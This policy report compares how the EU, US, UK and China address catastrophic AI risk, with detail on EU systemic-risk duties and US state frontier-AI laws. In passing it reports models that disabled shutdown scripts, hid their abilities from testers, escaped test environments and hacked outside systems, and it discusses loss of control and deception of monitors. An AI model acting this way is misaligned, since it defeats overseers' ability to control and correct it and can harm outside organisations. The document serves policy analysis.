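# How much attention AI policy in the EU, the US, the UK and China gives to catastrophic risk

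## What counts as attention to catastrophic risk, and where policy shows it

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic losses or a threat to human survival. Most AI policy concerns other things, such as privacy, discrimination and copyright. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China all address catastrophic risk somewhere in their policy, but in such different kinds of documents that it is hard to tell which gives it the most attention.

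On 14 September 2026, China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes standards under the direction of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the opening principles of the 48-page Chinese text, the committee calls for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development" and for work towards shared guidelines on "catastrophic risks" from AI. The framework is advisory. A foreign ministry spokesman described its contents as recommendations, according to a Press Trust of India report published by ETV Bharat as *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

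The EU's AI Act is a binding law of more than a hundred articles. It probably comes closest to addressing catastrophe in a passage of its preamble, which describes a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" (European Commission, *Recital 110*). The passage does not go as far as threats to human survival. But the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like those behind chatbots) up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

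A comparison of how much attention governments pay to catastrophic risk must first define attention, because the answer depends on how it is measured. China comes out ahead if we search the two texts for words about extinction, and the EU does if we look for penalties.

### Which risks count as catastrophic

Few official texts define "catastrophic risk". A 2025 California statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, defines it as "a foreseeable and material risk" of harm above numerical thresholds (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)). EU law uses "systemic risk", a wider category that covers significant effects of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market. The Chinese standards committee TC260 uses "catastrophic risk" in its principles but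 sets no numerical threshold for it.

There is more agreement about where a catastrophe might come from. The fullest official list is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to the AI Act, whose safety chapter the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces online. Under the Code, as CSET explains in its guide to the chapter, providers must always assess four risks:

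- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. The concern is that a model makes it much easier for a malicious person to design, obtain or release such a weapon, or makes the weapon much more destructive.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Here too a model might lower the barrier to entry, for example by finding software vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.
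- Loss of control, which the drafters describe as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Harmful manipulation: the strategic distortion of what large populations, or people who make high-stakes decisions, believe and do.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), gives a similar list under a heading that calls the four risks undisputed. That is too strong for manipulation, because the damage the Code's drafters have in mind is to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and it would probably build up over time without any single disaster. However, a model able to mislead a head of government in a crisis might cause a catastrophe of the ordinary kind. Whether to count manipulation matters for a comparison because governments regulate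 false and harmful content for many reasons. If every rule on disinformation counted as attention to catastrophe, a government that polices online speech closely would look very worried about extreme risk. It is safer to record manipulation separately, as a disputed fourth domain.

Loss of control belongs on the list, but the phrase covers a great deal. When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, prepared Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), its researchers found definitions so varied that they turned to scenarios instead. They reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and compared them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Three degrees came out of this:

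- "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The researchers call the boundaries approximate. Even so, the scale is useful here, since only the bounded and strict degrees amount to catastrophe.

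TC260's framework has material from both ends of that scale. One box recounts reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems. Most of these incidents look like deviation. The preface raises the much larger worry of whether AI that improves itself could outrun human foresight and control. Counting every mention of "loss of control" as attention to catastrophe will therefore overstate that attention. The Chinese term, 失控, is also ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing and distinguished two senses: a thing no longer working as its rules or users intend, and people losing control of the thing.

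### Four levels of attention

"Attention" here means how much a government's policy concerns a risk, at four levels: mention, provision, enforcement and resources.

A government mentions a risk when it names it in an official text. For example, the EU's legislators name CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control and self-replicating models in Recital 110 of the AI Act. Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to the legal guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

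At the level of provision, a text sets a legal duty or recommends a practice for dealing with the risk. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing their models' risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models.

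Enforcement requires a body that can make a company comply or punish it if it does not. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had such powers over the providers of the most advanced models. It can demand information, require a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines under Article 101. A company can be fined for withholding a document, so the fines are not specific to catastrophic risk.

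Resources are the money, staff and tests that a government devotes to the risk. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes one such test. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that studies advanced AI, was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, when the model got around the institute's isolated test environment. To run such a test, a government has to employ people who know how and give them computers and access to the model.

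It would be convenient if the levels rose and fell together, but there are good reasons why they come apart.

Binding duties are harder to pass than guidance, most obviously because they cost companies money. A committee can write "human survival" into a guidance document without costing any company anything, so few people have cause to object. Legislators who want a duty backed by a penalty must get it past the companies that would bear it and a governor or president who may refuse to sign. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier models, and then convened a working group whose report became the basis of SB 53. SB 53 became law and addresses much the same concern, but it is weaker. Committee analysts at the California State Assembly described it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency.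 BillTrack50 (2025), a legislative tracking service, puts its civil penalties at up to $1 million.

Governments also divide their treatment of catastrophic risk between documents. The EU's AI Act is general, and the Code of Practice contains the detailed account of loss of control. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove that a company has complied with the law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. But the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so the Code has some legal effect. Assessing EU policy therefore requires both the Code, which shows how explicitly the policy addresses loss of control, and the Act, which sets out the penalties.

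Having enforcement powers is also different from using them. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials describe technical dialogues with companies as their "first tool of choice" and reserve formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This may well be a sensible way to supervise a new industry, but it makes the maximum fine a poor guide to how strictly a regulator enforces the rules.

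Finally, a government can spend money on a risk without passing a law about it, or pass a law and then fail to hire anyone to apply it. Mentions of a risk still matter, since they may come years before a rule and help bring it about. Each government therefore needs a separate assessment at every level, because a single score would hide the contrast between the Chinese framework and the European law that raised the question.

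### Who makes AI policy, and in what form

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt them. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU opted for binding rules while regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and Parliament and the Council amended it in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. According to the Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice.

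American policy comes from several places. The president can issue executive orders, which direct federal agencies but do not by themselves create duties for companies. According to GCSP, President Trump ordered agencies in June 2026 to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, and he ruled out mandatory licensing. The agencies then write the guidance and run the tests. Congress can pass statutes that bind companies nationwide. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that imposes no duties. The statutes on frontier models come from the states, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A review of US policy therefore needs to cover both the state laws, which contain the binding rules, and the federal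 documents, which cover most of the testing.

The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act or to SB 53. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes the AI Security Institute, leads on AI policy and works largely through guidance, research and agreements with companies. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is typical in that it is voluntary, and the government intends to use it as the basis for a standard at a European standards body. British attention to catastrophic risk therefore appears mainly in the institute's research and spending, and very little of it appears in statutes.

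China has the longest chain of documents. The Communist Party's leadership sets the direction in party documents and speeches. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, for instance, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260's drafters use almost the same words in their September framework. The national legislature passes laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues policy opinions such as the "AI Plus" document of August 2025. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a state research institute for the telecommunications sector, credits that document with spreading AI throughout society. Ministries and regulators then write departmental rules and policies, often jointly. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence).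 They listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another edit of the Reuters report.

TC260 works at the technical end of this chain, and its documents vary in force. Some of China's national standards are mandatory and others only recommended. The committee's secretariat also publishes practice guides, which rank below the standards, to explain them and help organisations apply them. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and several state banks helped draft one such guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), released as a draft in January 2026. The AI Safety Governance Framework is a broader policy document. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists state research bodies, institutes and companies among those who prepared it under the regulator's guidance. Its voluntary advice carries more weight in China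 than a European or American reader might expect, because the regulator that guided the drafting also writes binding rules, though it is hard to tell from the text alone how much more. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, read the framework's previous version as evidence of growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

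### Two questions

The first question is how the four governments compare at each level: which ones name catastrophic risks, attach duties to them, can enforce those duties, and pay for staff and tests.

The second is whether anyone can measure this with one coding scheme, a fixed set of categories that researchers assign to passages or documents so that they can count and compare them. AGORA's editors have applied one scheme to both an earlier version of the Chinese framework, in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), and the European law, in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024). Both entries carry the status "enacted", although the framework is advisory and the Act is a statute with fines. That may do no harm in research on which topics governments write about. But to claim that one government takes catastrophe more seriously than another, a researcher would have to show that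 a category means the same thing in Chinese as in English, and decide how much weight to give one advisory document relative to one law.

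## What EU law requires of general-purpose AI with systemic risk

The EU's binding rules on extreme AI risk all depend on the term "systemic risk". Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on the model.

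This definition covers many kinds of harm, including damage to fundamental rights. Unlike the US state laws, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for harm to count as systemic. The definition is much narrower about the source of the harm, which must be a model's high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) limits these to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A recruitment tool that discriminates against women therefore poses no systemic risk in the legal sense, although the same bias might qualify if it arose from a leading model's capabilities and spread through thousands of products.

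### Which models the rules cover

The European Commission's *Article 51* (online edition, as of 27 July 2026) classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it.

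Suppose a company in Rotterdam plans a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The Rotterdam company can work out before training starts that its model will pass the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it, so the company cannot wait until it has a finished model to test.

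The company may argue in its notification that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. For example, most of the model's compute might have gone to translation between minor languages. The company bears the burden of proof. If it does not substantiate the argument well enough, the Commission must reject it and the model stays in the category. Even without a notification, the Commission can designate a model that it discovers itself.

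The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a less advanced model may still pose systemic risks through its reach, its scalability or its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks. The scientific panel, a body of independent experts, can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". Six months after designation, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

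Compute is a crude proxy for danger, because a large training run shows that a developer spent a lot of money but not whether the resulting model can answer questions about virology. The threshold is best understood as a way to decide which developers must do the assessment. Legislators expected the number to become outdated, and the Commission can change it by delegated act (secondary legislation that it adopts itself) to follow improvements in algorithms and hardware. The July 2026 text still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

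### The four duties, and the risks behind them

Once a model is in the category, Article 55 gives its provider four duties on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. The duty covers risks from developing the model as well as from selling and using it.
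- Keep track of serious incidents, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, so that an attacker cannot, say, copy the weights (the trained parameters).

Biological weapons and loss of control appear in Recital 110, not in Article 55. The recital first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. These include deliberate misuse, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that replicate themselves or train other models, harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy.

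The same passage mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This concerns a model that behaves in ways its developers or users did not want, although nobody has misused it. The wording is mild and would cover both a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files and a system that nobody can shut down. Still, because recitals carry weight in interpretation, a provider would struggle to argue that a proper assessment under Article 55 can leave out control.

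Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it contains no rule on when a model is too dangerous to release. The Act does not define how much risk may remain after mitigation, and the Code of Practice defines it only partly.

### From a list of risks to a decision to release

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its first commitment, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires a signatory to create, implement and keep up to date a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how the company will keep the systemic risks of its models acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the company goes through several steps before each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. The Rotterdam company signs the Code, so these requirements apply to it.

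The company starts by identifying risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes two parallel approaches. Every signatory lists the four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), whatever the model. To find others, the company considers possible harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and looks for its sources in the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (the tools, access and users it will have). Suppose several national hospital networks plan to use the Rotterdam model to schedule emergency care. A single fault could then disrupt hospitals in several countries, so the company adds this disruption as a fifth risk.

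Next it analyses each risk. For CBRN it might write a scenario in which a person with some biology training but no laboratory experience tries to produce a known pathogen. It collects outside research on how such attempts fail, tests whether the model helps overcome those obstacles, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. In the copy of the chapter published as *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A short quiz might be enough for a model that knows almost no biology, but the Rotterdam model correctly diagnoses most of the failed experiments testers describe to it, so a quiz could not rule out the risk.

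The company then compares the results with the acceptance criteria it had already set in its framework. Under the Code, these should include measurable risk tiers, defined at least by what a model can do. Suppose the company's middle tier begins where a model gives a novice substantial practical help with a biological weapon, and its framework rules out releasing such a model without strong safeguards. The results put the model in that tier, so the risk is unacceptable for now and the company may not proceed.

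So it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that screens questions and answers, and limits the biology functions to verified laboratories. It also pays outside experts to try to get around these safeguards, then repeats the analysis with the safeguards in place. As CSET explains, the cycle continues until every identified risk is at an acceptable level. An excellent result on manipulation therefore cannot make up for a bad one on biology.

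If the second round meets the criteria, the company releases the model, gives the AI Office a Model Report with its results and reasoning, and keeps monitoring how people use the model. The Code also sets deadlines for the incident reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". After learning of its model's involvement, the company has two days to send a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a theft of the model's weights, and ten days for a death.

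Most of the Code's requirements are demanding, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them, and the AI Office can challenge them, but two companies could follow the Code faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The Code therefore regulates how a company makes the decision much more tightly than what it decides. This seems to have been hard to avoid in 2025, when there was no agreed measure of how much help with a pathogen is too much.

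### Who signed, and what a signature changes

The Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the news site Arab48. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which shows that a company could object to the rules on copyright and transparency and still accept those on catastrophic risk.

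The duties apply to every provider in the category, whether or not it has signed the Code. Signing changes how a company shows that it has met them. Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on the Code until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request) is available. If a company followed such a standard, the law would presume it compliant on whatever the standard covers, whereas following the Code brings no such presumption. A company that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

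A non-signatory such as Meta has not committed to the Code's four headings, so it is free to organise its assessment differently. But given Recital 110, it would struggle to persuade the Commission that a method with no tests for biological or loss-of-control risks is adequate. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". If so, the AI Office is using the voluntary Code as a standard for all providers.

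### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had a series of escalating powers. It can first ask a provider for information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine it under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for the largest developers, whose turnover exceeds EUR 500 million.

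The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out in detail how far an evaluation can go. The Commission's evaluators may ask for the model's weights and source code, and for the means to inspect and modify the system while they interact with it. They can have the same access as the company's own employees, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what they tested. This secrecy is useful when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that knows the tests could train its model to pass them. In urgent cases, if there is a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the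 preliminary findings. The rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The first formal requests for information went out later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date may be the more reliable one, as Mätzler's firm represents providers and had the documents' title, "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes two sets:

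- The safety and security requests covered protection of the models, independent external evaluation, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not publish the names of the recipients.
- The transparency and copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues.

Arab48 reports instead that the replies of more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, concern safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and if it is right, the AI Office asked most of the companies known to have received a request in the first month about copyright and training data. That would be weak evidence of the office's priorities, because few companies build the most advanced models. The office had also been holding technical dialogues with those companies for a year, so it had less need to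 write to them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on their Article 55 duties.

On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, regards this as the first time the Commission publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

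In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen spoke at a summit in Dublin about the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, connects the requests with two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had left its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. The August safety requests covered the same topics, so she was probably describing the same letters.

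*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. However, Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. If the exclusion took precedence, a provider would have to assess the risk of its model escaping during testing, but perhaps only if the model was later placed on the market. That would be an odd result for a law concerned with loss of control, because the most capable models run first on their developers' own servers.

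Providers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. By early December 2026, the only publicly known enforcement was information requests and warnings, and no fine, restriction or recall of a general-purpose model had been announced. An information request does not establish that a company broke the law. Four months of enforcement is also a short time for an office in which 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

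The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not weaken the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission's edition of the AI Act marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and Articles 51, 52 and 92 are unmarked. The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category for uses such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. While legislators were still negotiating, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

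### Does the wide category dilute catastrophe?

These rules can be read as diluting attention to catastrophic risk, because they give a bioweapon the same legal label as biased output. Official explanations encourage this reading. In a single sentence of their 2024 questions and answers, Commission staff illustrate systemic risk with biological weapons, control over autonomous models, and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) again puts threats to fundamental rights beside CBRN incidents and loss of control. A practical worry is that safety teams and regulators have limited time, and a company could produce a long, credible file on bias and privacy while doing little about pathogens.

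The Code, by contrast, suggests that catastrophic risk is central in practice. The difference is clearest when we compare what a signatory has to do about each risk in Recital 110.

| Risk in Recital 110 | Treatment under the Code |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Every signatory must assess it |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Every signatory must assess them |
| Control and alignment with human intent | Every signatory must assess it, as loss of control |
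| Models that copy themselves or train others | Signatories examine this as a source of risk |
| Interference with critical infrastructure | Partly under cyber offence; otherwise if the provider identifies it |
| Disinformation | Partly under harmful manipulation; otherwise if the provider identifies it |
| Bias and discrimination | If the provider identifies it as a systemic risk |
| Loss of privacy | If the provider identifies it as a systemic risk |

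The risks that every signatory must assess are mostly the catastrophic ones. A template for developers, the sample *Safety Security Framework* (2025) hosted by the AI evaluation organisation METR, follows the same order. It lists the four specified risks as the "primary risk categories", and the developer identifies any others afterwards.

Someone who sees dilution can answer that the Code is voluntary and temporary. A harmonised standard may replace it, and Article 55 does not require the standard's writers to prioritise the same four risks. They can add that not all of the specified risks are catastrophic, since manipulation is a disputed case and "loss of control" has no minimum severity. These are good points, and the one about the standard seems more serious to me because the priorities could change without a vote in the European Parliament.

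The counterargument is that including other risks in the legal category does not reduce what a provider must do about catastrophic ones. A provider that has to assess discrimination still has to assess biological weapons to the same standard, and the Code does not let it do less on one because it has done more on the other. The breadth may even help with unfamiliar dangers, since a closed list from 2024 might have missed some way a model could cause a disaster, whereas "public health, safety, public security" will cover most of them.

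On balance, the dilution reading is right about the Act's wording but mostly wrong about what a signatory has to do. A company that follows the Code cannot release a model in the category without examining whether it helps with weapons of mass destruction, enables major cyberattacks or escapes control, but it may release one after deciding that privacy raises no systemic risk. Limited time is still a concern, for the AI Office as well as for companies. How the AI Office handles the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic will be better evidence on that than the definition.

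## What US state laws on frontier AI require

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute that deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk from AI. The three statutes define that risk by a number of casualties and a dollar amount of damage, whereas the EU uses a broad legal category and relies on a voluntary code to identify the worst dangers. As of December 2026, only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

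*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares these laws with pending bills, company commitments and the EU's rules up to June 2026. The three states' shared approach comes from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and would also have placed duties on operators of computing clusters. Governor Newsom said he vetoed it in 2024 because it set strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard to whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The later laws don't require developers to have this shutdown ability and rely mainly on disclosure.

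### One definition in three statutes

The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of their wording. Each applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other major modifications. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the Rotterdam company's model, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations, has to meet the EU's duties but falls outside all three state laws.

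Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains frontier models and whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. But the main penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large developers, so a smaller company that ignores these duties does not face those fines.

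Few models currently exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS, using estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, counted three in May 2026, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number may be higher, because developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used in training. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

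All three statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
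- evade the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so an incident that kills five people and seriously injures 50 meets the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

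Older summaries of New York's RAISE Act give a threshold of 100 deaths, the figure in the version legislators first passed in June 2025. MultiState, a legislative tracking service, reports in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that legislators then replaced much of the text with California's. The rewrite also removed a test that limited the law to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

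Under the clause on cyberattacks, an attack probably falls outside the definition, however many people it kills, if a criminal uses a frontier model to write the malware but directs the attack himself, because there is human oversight. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires every signatory to assess whether its model makes such an attacker more capable.

### Loss of control and deception

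Developers must report any "critical safety incident", and here the numerical thresholds matter much less. Four kinds of event qualify in all three states:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- theft or alteration of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury;
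- deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception clause applies even if no one is injured. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which seems sensible because developers would otherwise have to report their own safety research.

The three states therefore address loss of control more directly than the EU. Their laws include it in a binding definition and make it trigger a duty to report, while in the EU only a recital and a voluntary code deal with it. CSIS credits California with bringing loss of control into the American model through SB 53.

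The duty to report is still narrow. Unless it caused a catastrophe, an escape like that of the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face would have to be reported only if it killed or injured someone, or if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. An escape from a test environment that does no physical harm is a useful warning, but the developer may have no duty to tell the state about it.

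### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company's own staff use it.

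With each new model, the developer also publishes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and states how much outside evaluators were involved. It sends the state a separate summary covering its own internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the removals and keep the full version for five years.

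The laws differ mainly in deadlines, audits and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
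| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is the source for California's starting date. The enacted Illinois law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day deadline. In all three states, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

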